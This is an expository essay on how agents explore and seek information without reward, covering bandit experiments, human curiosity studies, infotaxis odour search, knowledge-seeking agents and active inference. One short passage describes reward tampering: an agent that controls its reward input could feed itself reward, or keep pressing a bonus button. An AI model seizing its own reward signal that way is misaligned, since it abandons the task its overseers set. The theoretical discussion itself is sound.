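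If they are right, the agents explored without seeking information. In the two-pull example, a Thompson sampler would start with the unknown arm half the time, because half of its draws for that arm exceed 0.5. It would choose the unknown arm just as often if it had only one pull. Such an agent needs neither a reward for information nor a forecast of the information's value.

Another method, ReMax, produces exploration by building the chance to try again into the training objective, without adding a bonus (*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, 2026). On Craftax, a large open-ended game environment, the ReMax agent was competitive with a tuned agent that received a bonus for varied actions.

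### Benefits without the drive

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a mind can get the benefits of curiosity without being curious. A robot sent for coffee can avoid walking in front of a truck without fearing death, because it can't deliver the coffee if it is wrecked. Similarly, an effective AI probably has to notice surprises and study them until it can explain them, but it could do this because explanations help with its other goals. Soares allows that an AI might develop something like a human drive, but he denies that the useful behaviour proves it has one.

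The two-pull agent is a small example of how ordinary reward can be enough to produce information-seeking. It tries the unknown arm first, even though it values information only for the reward it can earn by using it. But this agent already knows how to use what it finds. A learner that can't yet do this may get nothing from exploring, and so may never learn to explore.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found this problem in practice. They used slot machines with one safe arm that always paid 0.5. The other arms, as a group, paid 0 on average, but usually one of them was better than the safe arm. Over 100 pulls, an agent does best by searching for that better arm and then staying with it. RL², an established method that trains agents on their total reward, learned to pull only the safe arm in four of five runs. When the safe arm paid 0, the same method learned to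 explore well.

If the known arm in the two-pull example instead gives a reward of 0.55, a skilled agent should still start with the unknown arm, for an expected total of 1.108 against 1.100. A beginner that makes its second pull at random expects only 1.025 if it starts with the unknown arm, and 1.075 if it starts with the known one. Early training therefore teaches the beginner to avoid the unknown arm before it has learned to use the information from it.

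Norman and Clune saw the same failure in agents that had to move. In their simulated mazes, an agent could see three reward locations but had to visit one to find out whether it gave +1 or −1, and each had a 30% chance of giving +1. Agents trained with RL² or with VariBAD, a similar method, learned to spin on the spot and never approached any of the locations.

First-Explore trains one policy to collect reward and another to explore. The exploring policy is rewarded when its discoveries help the collecting policy earn more. Together, the two policies averaged 0.47 in the mazes, where perfect play would earn at most 0.64. The training signal comes entirely from ordinary reward, which supports the view that nothing else is needed. But the exploring policy is no longer penalized for the reward it loses while exploring, and its training signal is close to a direct reward for useful information.

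### Curiosity as a guide to useful knowledge

Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, apply the idea to people. They imagine a person surrounded by many things that may turn up again, each of which will bring a reward if the person then responds correctly. The value of the person's knowledge is

V = Σ p × c

where p is the probability that a thing will turn up again and c is the person's confidence of responding correctly. Curiosity about a thing is the rate at which more exposure to it would increase V. On their learning curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, curiosity is proportional to p × (1 − c) for things that are equally easy to learn.

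Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people are most curious about entirely new things or partly familiar ones. The formula allows both. If everything is equally likely to turn up again, curiosity is greatest where confidence is lowest. If that likelihood rises in proportion to past exposure, new things are hardly worth learning about, and curiosity peaks at a confidence of about 63%.

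Dubey and Griffiths tested this online with 40 trivia questions, analysing data from 253 people. Participants could reveal any answer by waiting ten seconds, and ten of the questions would return in a quiz that paid for correct answers. One group knew the quiz would favour questions they had felt confident about, and the other knew it would draw questions at random. People in the random-draw group revealed answers more often when they were less confident. The other group most often revealed answers to questions they felt moderately confident about.

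In a second experiment, participants practised three games before a paid round that used one of them. They spent about 9 of their 30 practice guesses on the hardest game when all three were equally likely to appear, and about 16 when it had an 80% chance of appearing.

People adjusted their learning to what they expected to need, but someone with no curiosity who only wanted the bonus would have done the same. Dubey and Griffiths count this as curiosity because they define curiosity as information seeking, whatever the motive. The curiosity ratings that participants gave before they heard how the quiz would work are harder to attribute to the bonus. In both groups, these ratings peaked at moderate confidence. The formula fits this pattern if people assume that familiar topics tend to come up again, but the experiment did not test that assumption.

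The analysis also describes what curiosity is for without specifying its mechanism. Dubey and Griffiths suppose that people have a sense of curiosity that roughly tracks the value of knowledge, rather than calculating that value exactly. That sense could work as an intrinsic reward.

### When the information is no use

Information that cannot affect any later reward has no value to a planner. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* gives the example of a clairvoyant who charges $100 to reveal whether stock prices will rise. A client should pay only if acting on the answer will earn more than $100, so a client with no money to invest should pay nothing. Yet people and animals often seek information they cannot use, and some animals give up food for it.

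Defenders of the ordinary-reward view can reply that such behaviour follows a rule of thumb that evolution or experience shaped in settings where information was usually useful. Dubey and Griffiths explain the appeal of British detective shows this way. Knowing who committed a real murder nearby would matter a lot, and a well-acted drama supplies the same cues. They call these shows the donuts of curiosity, because a taste for sugar and fat also served our ancestors better than it serves people surrounded by cheap food.

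Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, give the reply a more testable form. Their starlings preferred an option with a lower chance of food if a signal straight after the choice showed whether food was coming, even though they could not use the information. They did not show this preference when the signal came just before the outcome. Vasconcelos and colleagues show that the same preferences would maximise a forager's gains if it could act on the information, as a predator does when it abandons a hopeless chase.

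Suppose a predator's chases last ten minutes, and it catches hares half the time but squirrels only a fifth of the time. A squirrel that will escape runs straight up a tree, so the predator can give up at once. If new prey is always nearby, it catches a squirrel every ten minutes on average and a hare every twenty. If it had to spend ten minutes on every chase, including the failed ones, it would catch a squirrel only every fifty minutes. A preference for early news would therefore get this predator more food in the wild, but less in a laboratory where it had to wait out every delay.

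The timing result fits this story, since late news would not help a predator either. But *To know or not to know?*, a review of the animal studies, also considers a drive to reduce uncertainty, learned attraction to signals of good news, and the pleasure of anticipating a reward. Early news would end uncertainty sooner and leave more time for anticipation, so these accounts could also predict the timing result. In humans, *Individual differences in information-seeking* found that the expected usefulness of information predicted how much participants wanted it, but so did its expected effect on their feelings and how often they thought about the topic.

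The heuristic reply explains why an animal might have come to seek information, but it also drops the claim that the animal is pursuing ordinary reward when it does so. A starling that gives up food for a useless signal is responding to something other than the amount of food it will get. If past usefulness has made the signal attractive in itself, the bird has the kind of intrinsic reward that this view was meant to avoid.

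## Agents steered by expected information alone

An agent can also choose each move by how much it expects to learn from it, without receiving a reward for expected or actual learning. It doesn't need a plan for using what it learns. If such an agent reliably approaches a place, approach doesn't require a task reward or a learned value function.

### Following a scent that has no slope

The best-studied agent of this kind searches for the source of a smell. A bacterium can find food by moving towards higher concentrations of a nutrient. A moth can't find a mate that way, because turbulent air breaks the scent into patches, which reach the moth in brief bursts with long gaps between them. Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman (2007), in *‘Infotaxis’ as a strategy for searching without gradients*, explain that waiting can help a searcher average out the fluctuations and sense which of two neighbouring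 spots has more odour, but that far from the source the average concentration is so low that the wait becomes extremely long.

Their alternative is infotaxis, a search rule that chooses the move expected to most reduce uncertainty about the source's location. The searcher keeps a map of the probability that each cell of a grid contains the source. After each detection or silence, it updates the map using Bayes' rule and a model of how often a source at a given distance would produce a detection. Suppose a source in cell X would produce 0.5 detections a second where the searcher now stands, and a source in cell Y only 0.1. A silent second cuts the odds of X against Y by a third, while a second with one detection multiplies them by about 3.4. If the searcher visits a cell without finding the source, that cell's probability drops to zero.

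The entropy of the map, S, measures how uncertain the searcher is about the source's position. For each neighbouring cell j, and for standing still, the searcher calculates the change in entropy it should expect:

ΔS = P(j) × (−S) + [1 − P(j)] × (ρ₀ΔS₀ + ρ₁ΔS₁ + ρ₂ΔS₂ + …)

P(j) is the probability on the map that the source is in cell j. If the source is there, the search ends and the entropy falls by S, all the entropy that remained. With probability 1 − P(j), the source is somewhere else and the searcher has only the odour that reaches j. ρ₀ is the probability of no detections there in one time step, ρ₁ the probability of one detection, and so on. ΔS₀, ΔS₁ and the rest are the resulting changes in entropy, including the effect of ruling out cell j. The searcher makes the move with the largest expected fall in entropy.

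Vergassola and colleagues call P(j) × (−S) the exploitative term, because it favours the cells where the source is most likely to be. The other part of the equation favours cells where the searcher would learn a lot even without finding the source.

The two parts can conflict. In a simplified example, a searcher is in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and its map gives a probability of 0.4 that the source is in the cell to its east, 0.3 that it is in the cell to its west, and 0.3 that it is in the north-west corner. The searcher smells the source half the time when their cells share a side, and never from farther away. The entropy of this map is 1.089 nats.

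| Move | Expected fall from finding the source (nats) | Expected fall from what it learns otherwise (nats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0.327 | 0.440 | 0.767 |
| East | 0.436 | 0.237 | 0.673 |
| North | 0 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Stay | 0 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| South | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The searcher goes west, although the source is more likely to be in the east. From the western cell it could also smell a source in the north-west corner, and a detection would settle where the source is. From the eastern cell it could smell neither of the other two candidates, so if the source wasn't there, those two would remain equally likely.

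Vergassola and colleagues ran infotaxis on a grid of 512 by 512 cells, where an odour particle typically travelled about 50 cells before it decayed. Without wind, the searcher spiralled outwards until its detections favoured one direction. When it started far from the source, its average search time increased in proportion to the distance, whereas the time needed to average out noise in the concentration increases exponentially with distance. With wind, the searcher alternated between steady progress upwind and wide sweeps across the wind. Moths and birds show these patterns, which biologists call zigzagging and casting.

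They also ran the searcher through recorded images of dye in a real turbulent flow. Dye patches cause detections to come in clusters, but the searcher's model treated every detection as independent, so the searcher circled places where it had just detected dye. Even so, the search took only about twice as long as it did when detections really were independent.

The resemblance to moths is weak evidence about how moths steer. Vergassola and colleagues themselves warn that "similarity in trajectories does not imply identity of causal mechanisms", and they find it hard to imagine a single cell, such as a sperm cell following a chemical signal, doing the calculation.

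### Which gradient is missing

In the title of the 2007 paper, "without gradients" refers to gradients of odour. Infotaxis still uses a gradient of expected information, and Vergassola and colleagues compare the role of information in their method to that of concentration in a bacterium's search. Detections are more frequent near the source, so the searcher learns faster there on average, and moves expected to yield more information tend to bring it closer.

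Infotaxis shows that an agent can approach a place without a reward gradient, but not that it can do so without any gradient. The searcher receives no reward for arriving or for learning, and it stores no values from past trips. At every step, it recalculates the expected information gains from its current map.

The exploitative term pushes the searcher towards likely positions only because finding the source would end the searcher's uncertainty, so it is not a reward for reaching the source. If the searcher already knows where the source is, S is zero and so is every expected change in S. The searcher then has no reason to take the last few steps, whereas one with a reward for arrival would walk straight to the source.

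This failure happens in practice. In *Searching for a source without gradients*, Loisy and Eloy (2021) found that when the odour was strong and the search area small, an infotactic searcher could locate the source from a distance after a few detections, and was then "lost". They suggest an easy repair, adding an instruction to go to the source once its position is certain, but that instruction gives the searcher a goal other than information.

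Infotaxis also depends on information being available nearly everywhere. Because it looks only one step ahead, it would get stuck in the empty corridor outside the three rooms. The odour searcher avoids this problem because it can learn something in almost every cell, either by detecting scent or by failing to detect it where it might have been.

The designers also made a choice that looks a little like a preference. They wanted the searcher to find the source, so they defined its entropy as uncertainty about the source's position only. Learning about the texture of the ground or the behavior of the wind doesn't in itself reduce this entropy, even if a step in the wrong direction would reveal a great deal about them. This choice doesn't put a reward into the equation, but it explains why gathering information takes the searcher somewhere useful.

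### How well uncertainty stands in for distance

A searcher that reduces uncertainty quickly may still take longer than necessary to find the source. In the three-by-three grid, a search that opens with a move west takes 2.7 steps on average, even with perfect play afterwards, compared with 2.5 for one that opens with a move east. Infotaxis moves west because entropy does not include the distance the searcher would have to walk back.

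Loisy and Eloy describe the best possible search as a planning problem in which each step adds a penalty of one. The ideal searcher chooses the move that minimises the number of steps remaining, averaged over what it might observe. Infotaxis uses the same rule with entropy in place of the number of steps remaining. The two rules would always agree if the number of steps remaining were a linear function of entropy, but it isn't, because entropy is zero whenever the searcher knows where the source is, however far away it is.

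Yet infotaxis performed well in their simulations, which covered spaces of one to four dimensions. In almost all settings, it failed to find the source less than 0.1% of the time. Simpler rules, such as always moving to the neighbouring cell most likely to contain the source, typically failed more than 1% of the time and sometimes more than 10%.

Loisy and Eloy then tried to beat it. Planning several steps of information gain ahead helped less than one might expect. In two dimensions it cut the average search time by 3% in a small search area and 11% in a larger one, and in one case looking five steps ahead was worse than looking one step ahead. They had more success with a rule they call space-aware infotaxis, which minimises the expected value of

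J = log₂(D + 2^(H−1) − 1/2)

where D is the average distance to the source according to the map, and H is the map's entropy in bits. The expression inside the logarithm is a rough estimate of the steps remaining. It adds the distance to the time needed to check all the cells where the source might be. Because J includes distance, the searcher still walks to a source whose position it knows. Space-aware infotaxis reduced the average search time by 10–50% in one dimension, 5–15% in two and only 2–3% in three. It is still an approximation, and in the three-by-three grid it would also go west. It also stopped working in two and three dimensions when the source was very weak.

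They also trained neural networks to estimate the remaining search time directly. The resulting policies were probably close to optimal and beat infotaxis by 20–50% in one dimension and about 5–15% in two, almost the same margins as space-aware infotaxis.

Loisy and Eloy argue that infotaxis performs close to optimally, even though it ignores the expected remaining search time, because that time is a concave function of the searcher's beliefs. It is therefore lowest when the searcher is certain of one location, which is also when entropy is zero. In higher dimensions there are more places to rule out, so the searcher spends more of its time on moves for which gaining information is the best policy.

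A defender of reward can argue that if infotaxis works because entropy roughly tracks how long the rest of the search will take, then information is a stand-in for ordinary value, as it was in the account of curiosity as a guide to useful knowledge. An engineer would have good reason to choose infotaxis on those grounds, and perhaps evolution would favour something like it too. But the searcher never estimates how long the search will take. Its moves follow from its map and the entropy equation, and someone who knew both could predict them without knowing that anybody wanted the search to be short.

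Loisy and Eloy don't think moths or crustaceans could carry out infotaxis in this form, since it requires a spatial map, a perfect memory and an accurate model of how odour spreads. Other researchers have proposed it as a model of how a nematode worm searches. Infotaxis therefore shows that approach without reward is possible for animals, but it doesn't establish whether they do it.

### Agents whose only aim is knowledge

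*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defines an agent that tries to learn about its whole world, rather than answer one question as the odour searcher does. The agent considers a large set of hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions, and acts to explore that world as well as possible. Orseau presents this as an alternative to reinforcement learning that needs no teacher to supply rewards.

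These agents plan ahead, so they can cross the corridor. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines them as maximising the total information they expect to gain by some future time step. An agent at the far end of our corridor needs three moves to enter Learnable, so it expects to gain nothing if it plans only three steps ahead. With four steps, it can also flip one coin and expects to gain 0.193 nats. With thirteen, it can flip all ten coins once and expects to gain 1.93 nats.

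Planning brings back a slope in expected information. With four steps left, the agent can expect 0.193 nats from Far, 0.386 from Middle and 0.579 from Near, because a shorter walk leaves time for more flips. This slope has the same shape as a value function for reward, but it is measured in nats and comes from the agent's forecast. Telling the agent the bias of every coin would flatten the slope immediately, whereas a slope learned from bonuses takes several visits to flatten.

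The agent's behaviour depends heavily on which quantity it adds up. The 2011 version seeks entropy, meaning observations it finds hard to predict. That works in a deterministic world, where only ignorance makes an observation hard to predict. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that in such worlds the agent's behaviour eventually becomes optimal. In a world with chance in it, the agent treats noise as knowledge. After it had flipped each coin in Learnable once, it would predict every one of them with odds of two to one, for an average surprise of 0.637 nats. A coin in Noise would still offer 0.693, so the agent would move to Noise and never have a reason to return.

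Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this with an agent called KL-KSA. It maximises expected information gain, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a flip in Noise has no value to it. They prove that the agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids traps it can't escape. A trap where every observation is the same would suit an agent that aimed only to predict well, but KL-KSA would learn nothing there.

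KL-KSA is the purest case of approach to information without reward, and the furthest from any existing system. In its most general form, it considers every world that a computer program could generate, including random ones, and gives simpler worlds more weight. No real machine could do this exactly. Orseau and colleagues tested KL-KSA on toy problems, and it behaved as they expected.

An agent like this also ignores whether information is important. It would study the coins in Learnable just as carefully if nothing depended on them. *Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes a measure that resembles information gain but takes the rewards in the environment into account, so that the agent explores more where the reward is high. An engineer may well want this, but the agent is then no longer steered by information alone.

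### Two currencies and a switch

Animals need food as well as knowledge, so an account of information seeking has to explain how they choose between the two. The bonus methods put the values of both on one scale and add them. In *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, Peterson and Verstynen (2022) propose that an animal instead has separate policies for collecting reward and collecting information, and that the policy with the higher expected value at each moment takes control.

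An animal that is still learning can't know these values accurately, so Peterson and Verstynen simplify the rule to use only the most recent payoffs:

- seek reward if R ≥ E − η
- otherwise, seek information

R is the last reward, E is the value of the last piece of information, and η is a threshold, called boredom, that stops the animal from studying trivial details forever.

Peterson and Verstynen define E by how much an observation changes the animal's memory, regardless of what the animal learns or whether it is true. An observation that changes nothing has no value, learning never has negative value, and the value of repeating the same observation must eventually fall below η. They accept the odd consequence that learning a falsehood also has value, and point out that people seek out fiction and conspiracy theories. Their argument depends mostly on two further assumptions, both of which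 they call conjectures. The first is that reward and information are equally important for survival, and the second is that curiosity is enough to solve every exploration problem in which learning is possible.

An agent that switches between seeking reward and seeking information can choose differently from one that adds an information bonus to reward. Suppose one option offers 0.6 units of reward and no information, another offers 0.6 units of information and no reward, and a third offers 0.5 units of each. An agent that adds the two with equal weight takes the third option, for a total of 1.0. The switching agent never takes it, because it is only second best for reward and second best for information. An experimenter could look for this difference in animals.

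In simulations, Peterson and Verstynen compared their switching agent with seven others on slot-machine tasks. Some of the others sought only reward, and the rest added various bonuses. The switching agent collected about as much reward as the best of them, and sometimes slightly more. Its advantage was clearest on a task where the best arm became worse for the first 20 trials before recovering. The other agents did little better than chance there because following reward led them away from the best arm. The switching agent's advantage increased when the researchers chose each agent's settings at random instead of tuning them.

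Another experiment tested movement. Twenty targets on a grid gave off a noisy scent, and the agents had 100 runs to learn to find a target and stay there for a continuous reward. The switching agent and an agent with an information bonus both reached the maximum, but the switching agent reached it sooner. A simulated agent that followed the scent's gradient did not improve.

These results support the claim that an agent can explore well without exploring for the sake of reward. They are weaker evidence that information can guide movement without a value function, because the switching agent learned the value of information with the same kind of update rule it used for reward. In the simulation, that value spread backwards from place to place, much as the bonus did in our corridor.

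The separation is also incomplete, because the agent has to measure reward and information on the same scale to decide whether R is at least E − η. Suppose it flips a Learnable coin, gains 0.193 nats and earns a penny for heads. If it counts money in pence, R is 1 and the agent turns to reward. If it counts in pounds, R is 0.01 and the agent goes on exploring, as long as η is small. The assumption that reward and information are equally important is meant to set the scale, but it doesn't determine how many nats a reward such as a meal is worth.

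Peterson and Verstynen acknowledge they haven't shown that their account describes animal behaviour in detail, but they offer predictions that could count against it if they fail. An animal should explore in the same way when a reward is present, each of its exploratory choices should be predictable, and its behaviour should fall into distinct periods of exploring and collecting.

### Reward by another name

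Someone who thinks that approach needs reward can reply that any quantity an agent maximises is a reward, whatever its designers call it. Each of these agents calculates a number for its options and picks the option with the highest. The reply is especially strong against the switching agent because, in Peterson and Verstynen's own equations, it maximises a single sum in which each step contributes either its reward or its information, whichever is larger.

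They partly accept the point. They write that if reward means any quantity that motivates behaviour, then the value of information is an intrinsic reward, but they deny that it is interchangeable with rewards from the environment. A rat that shares a potato chip has less left, while a student who shares an idea still has all of it. This difference between food and knowledge is real but matters little here, because warmth from a fire isn't used up by sharing either, and it can still be a reward.

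In a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau argued that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge. In the standard formalism, which *AIXIjs* (2017) sets out, reward comes from the environment as part of what the agent perceives, so an agent that gains control of that input can send itself as much reward as it likes. It gains no information from observations it has made up, because it already knows what they will be.

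If pressing the button in the corridor delivers a bonus without a coin flip, an agent that plans to receive as many bonuses as possible will stay there and keep pressing it. KL-KSA might press the button a few times to find out what it does. Once further presses give it no new information, it goes to the coins.

The defender of reward can adapt to this too, by defining the agent's reward as the change in its beliefs and having it judge every plan by that definition instead of by the signal it would receive. Such an agent would also leave the button alone. Orseau describes knowledge seeking as a utility function, so he doesn't deny that his agent maximises something. He claims that the quantity comes from the agent's own beliefs rather than from a signal that the environment delivers.

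Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "reward" means. If it covers anything an agent maximises, then infotaxis has a reward, and so does every other rule that ranks its options by a number. The claim that approach needs a reward gradient is then true by definition and can't explain why one agent goes to Learnable and another to Noise. Infotaxis is a counterexample if "reward" means a number the agent receives and learns from. The searcher's own forecast of how much it will learn rises towards the source, and disappears once the searcher knows where the source is.

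## Active inference: preferences and curiosity in one quantity

An infotactic searcher has no reason to take the last few steps to a source it has already located. Active inference provides a reason without giving the agent a reward. The agent's model of the world assigns extra probability to preferred outcomes, and the agent acts to make its observations fit the model. The same calculation leads it to seek information.

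### From surprise to expected free energy

A generative model is an agent's probabilistic account of how its observations arise. In active inference, it also contains the agent's preferences, written as probabilities. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) gives the example of blood temperature. An animal's model assigns a high probability to 37°C, so any other reading is surprising, and the animal acts to avoid that surprise.

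The theory measures the mismatch between an agent and its model by free energy:

F = D(Q(x)‖P(x|o)) − ln P(o)

Here o is what the agent has just observed, x is everything it can't observe directly, Q is its belief and P is its model. The first term measures how far the agent's belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give, and perception reduces it. The second term is the surprisal of the observation, which no change of belief can reduce. For example, if the model gives tails a probability of 0.2, a tail has a surprisal of 1.609 nats. All the agent can do is act so that it sees fewer tails in future.

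To choose an action, the agent therefore estimates the free energy it would lead to. This is the expected free energy, G:

G = E[ln Q(x) − ln P(o, x)]

E is the average over what the agent predicts will happen if it takes the action, and Q(x) is its belief before the new observation. The joint probability P(o, x) equals P(o) × P(x|o), so

G = E[−ln P(o)] − E[ln P(x|o) − ln Q(x)]

The first average measures how surprising the outcomes would be to an agent that expected to get what it prefers. In the second average, P(x|o) is what the agent should believe after the observation. Active inference replaces it with the agent's own updated belief, which turns the second average into the expected information gain. An agent that minimises G therefore looks for outcomes that are both preferred and informative.

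The table gives G for one flip in each of the three rooms, first for an agent that prefers heads and tails equally and then for one whose model gives heads a probability of 0.8.

| Room | Expected information gain (nats) | G with flat preferences | G with heads at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.723 |
| Familiar | 0.023 | 0.670 | 0.339 |
| Noise | 0 | 0.693 | 0.916 |

With flat preferences, every outcome adds the same 0.693 nats to G, so the rooms differ only in the information they offer. The agent goes to Learnable, and if it sums G over several future steps, it can cross the empty corridor to get there, like the knowledge-seeking planner in the last section. When the preferred probability of heads is 0.8, it goes to Familiar, where heads are common. It switches from Learnable to Familiar when that probability passes about 0.605.

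Active inference measures both preferences and information in nats, but how much a meal counts relative to a piece of knowledge still depends on how sharp the preferences are. The modeller has to choose that sharpness. Whether the preferences give heads a probability of 0.55 or 0.8 determines which room the agent enters.

*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) shows that the same total, G, also equals risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden facts. With flat preferences, Learnable has no risk and an ambiguity of 0.5, while Familiar has a risk of 0.368 and an ambiguity of 0.302. Under the first split, the agent passes over Familiar because there is little to learn there, but under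 the second, it is mainly because the outcomes there are less evenly mixed than the agent prefers. Both splits give the same G, so the formula alone doesn't establish that the agent is curious rather than fond of variety.

### Where the information term comes from

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) examined the claim, often made by supporters of active inference, that curiosity follows from minimising free energy. They found that the expected free energy, G, is not simply the ordinary free energy extended into the future. A more natural extension, which they call the free energy of the future, has no term that favours information. G is this quantity minus the expected information gain.

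Ordinary free energy uses the agent's belief after an observation, whereas G uses its belief before the observation. Replacing the earlier belief with the later one in G removes exactly the information gain. An agent with flat preferences and accurate beliefs would then score 0.693 in all three rooms and have no reason to enter Learnable. So an active inference agent's curiosity comes from how its designers define expected free energy, not from the general aim of avoiding surprise. Millidge and colleagues also proposed another objective, the free energy of the expected future, which they designed to keep the information seeking but give it a firmer mathematical basis.

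*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) examines which objectives lead to information seeking and distinguishes two families. An agent with an evidence objective favours outcomes that are probable under its preferences, which is equivalent to maximising reward. An agent with a divergence objective tries to make the whole distribution of predicted outcomes match the preferred one.

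Suppose the agent's preferred distribution is 80% heads, and it can choose between two coins it knows well, one that always lands heads and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Under an evidence objective, it picks the coin that always lands heads, because that coin's average surprisal under the preferred distribution is 0.223 nats, compared with 0.500 for the other. Under a divergence objective, it picks the 80% coin, which matches its preferred distribution exactly. Millidge and colleagues suggest that this could explain probability matching, the tendency of people in some choice experiments to pick each option about as often as it is rewarded.

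Reward-maximising objectives lack the information term because they average a fixed score over the outcomes. Two actions with the same average score therefore rank equally, even if one would teach the agent far more. A divergence objective also subtracts the entropy of the predicted outcomes, so it favours actions whose results the agent can't predict, and some of that unpredictability is information the agent could gain.

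With flat preferences, the divergence is zero in both Learnable and Noise, because the agent predicts even odds in each. A divergence objective over outcomes would therefore get the agent out of Familiar, but wouldn't guide it to Learnable rather than Noise. Expected free energy separates the two rooms by adding the ambiguity, which is 0.5 nats in Learnable and 0.693 in Noise.

Millidge (2021), in his thesis *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, uses the same distinction to organise exploration methods from several fields. The distinction concerns what the objective explicitly includes, and an agent can still explore under an evidence objective, as the two-pull agent did.

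### Information about states and about parameters

An agent can be uncertain about the present state of its world or about the rules by which the world works. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a cup of tea. The drinker may not know whether the cup contains milk, which is a hidden state, or how milky tea tastes, which is a parameter of the drinker's model. Once learned, the parameter applies to every later cup.

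In a simulation, a rat in a T-shaped maze chose between an arm that always held a small reward and one that held a large reward with a probability the rat didn't know. A rat that valued information about parameters, such as this probability, first tried the risky arm. When the true probability was 50%, the rat had learned this by about the tenth trial and moved to the safe arm. When the probability was 75%, the rat stayed with the risky arm.

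The researchers then removed the information about parameters from the rat's evaluation of its options. A rat that reliably took the option it rated best was now very unlikely to discover that the 75% arm was better. A rat could find out only if its choices were random enough to send it there.

In a second version, the rat knew that the risky arm gave a reward either 75% or 25% of the time, and a cue elsewhere in the maze showed which applied. The rat visited the cue before every choice if the probability changed at random between trials, but eventually went straight to the risky arm if it stayed the same. Without the value of information about hidden states, the rat ignored the cue and kept taking the safe arm.

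So this rat approached a place that held no food because of what it would learn there. The simulation doesn't show that information alone would have drawn it, since the rat also preferred food, and a planner that optimized only for food could have visited the cue too. But removing the information term while keeping the preferences the same stopped the visits, so the term caused them in this agent.

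Seeking information about hidden states and seeking information about parameters can favor opposite choices. A rat that seeks only information about hidden states avoids an arm it knows pays off half the time, because that arm is ambiguous. If the rat doesn't yet know the probability, it can learn about it by choosing the same arm. When Schwartenbeck and colleagues removed the cue, the rat that sought only information about hidden states always took the safe arm, even when the risky one paid off 85% of the time. When the cue was present and the probability changed on every trial, this rat clearly did better than one that sought only information about parameters.

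Unlike people, Schwartenbeck and colleagues' agent doesn't value information more when it has more choices left in which to use it. They acknowledge that this conflicts with experiments on human exploration.

The division also lets noise attract an active inference agent. The three-room calculation treated a coin's bias as the unknown and the flip as an observation. A programmer could instead treat the coin's face as a hidden state that the agent discovers by looking. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) show in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that when an agent can see its state directly, the information about states equals the entropy of the state it predicts. This entropy stays above zero wherever the world changes at random, however well the agent knows the rules.

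A first flip in Learnable would then provide 0.886 nats (0.693 about the face and 0.193 about the bias), compared with 0.693 in Noise. The agent would start in Learnable but end up in Noise, like Orseau's entropy-seeking agent. Whether active inference avoids noise therefore depends on what the modeller labels as a state.

### A bacterium that never finds out

Preferences can keep an agent from learning how to satisfy them. Tschantz and colleagues showed this with a simulated bacterium that senses whether a chemical's concentration rises or falls in the direction it faces. The bacterium can run forward or tumble into a new random direction, and it prefers to sense a rising concentration. To reach the chemical's source, it should run when the concentration rises and tumble when the concentration falls, but it starts with a random model of what each action does.

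The researchers compared four ways of choosing actions while the bacterium learned: by preference alone, by information about the model's parameters alone, by both together as in expected free energy, and at random. After 4,000 learning steps, they tested whether each model could bring a bacterium at least 50 units closer to the source in 1,000 steps. Of the bacteria that had learned by preference alone, 36% couldn't do this, and extending the learning to 10,000 steps made no difference. All the bacteria that had learned in the other three ways could.

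One of the failed bacteria tumbled constantly. Its model predicted that when the concentration was rising, tumbling was more likely than running to keep it rising. Because the bacterium never ran, it never collected the evidence that would have corrected this prediction. Tschantz and colleagues call this a bad bootstrap.

They then gave a poor model of this kind to a bacterium that minimised expected free energy. It also tumbled for about the first 900 steps. As it learned what tumbling did, it had less left to learn from tumbling, until running scored better because the bacterium still knew little about it. It then ran, found that running kept the concentration rising, and continued because it preferred that result.

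In this case, information led the bacterium to try an action, and preference, not information, then drew it to the source. Bacteria that chose actions only by information learned more accurate models but had no tendency to move towards the source while learning. For this reason, Tschantz and colleagues had every bacterium use expected free energy in the final test.

Random actions were enough to escape the trap in such a small world, which also weakens the case for curiosity. Information seeking produced better models than random action only when the researchers used a much larger set of states. Still, bacteria using expected free energy reached the source reliably after less learning. Tschantz and colleagues say they don't intend the model as a realistic account of bacteria.

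### Two moves in a maze

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses another T-maze to argue that an active inference agent, whose preferences are log probabilities, differs from an agent that adds an information bonus to a numerical reward. One top arm pays $1,000 for each step the agent spends there, and the other costs it $1,000. The middle and the bottom pay nothing, but a cue at the bottom shows which top arm is which. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves.

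| Agent | First move | Total after two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | bottom | $1,000 for certain |
| Expected reward | random, including staying | $750 on average |
| Expected reward plus information gain | any arm, at random | $2,000, $1,000 or $0, equally likely |

On this account, the reward agent is indifferent at first because every location has an expected reward of zero. The agent with the information bonus leaves the middle, but has no preference between learning from the cue and learning by risking a top arm. Da Costa and colleagues conclude that active inference makes an agent both sensitive to information and averse to risk, whereas the bonus only makes it sensitive to information.

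The reward agent does badly because it considers only its first move. An agent that planned both moves would expect $1,000 from going to the bottom or to a top arm, and nothing from staying. It would leave the middle even without an information term, for the same reason that the two-pull agent tried the unknown arm.

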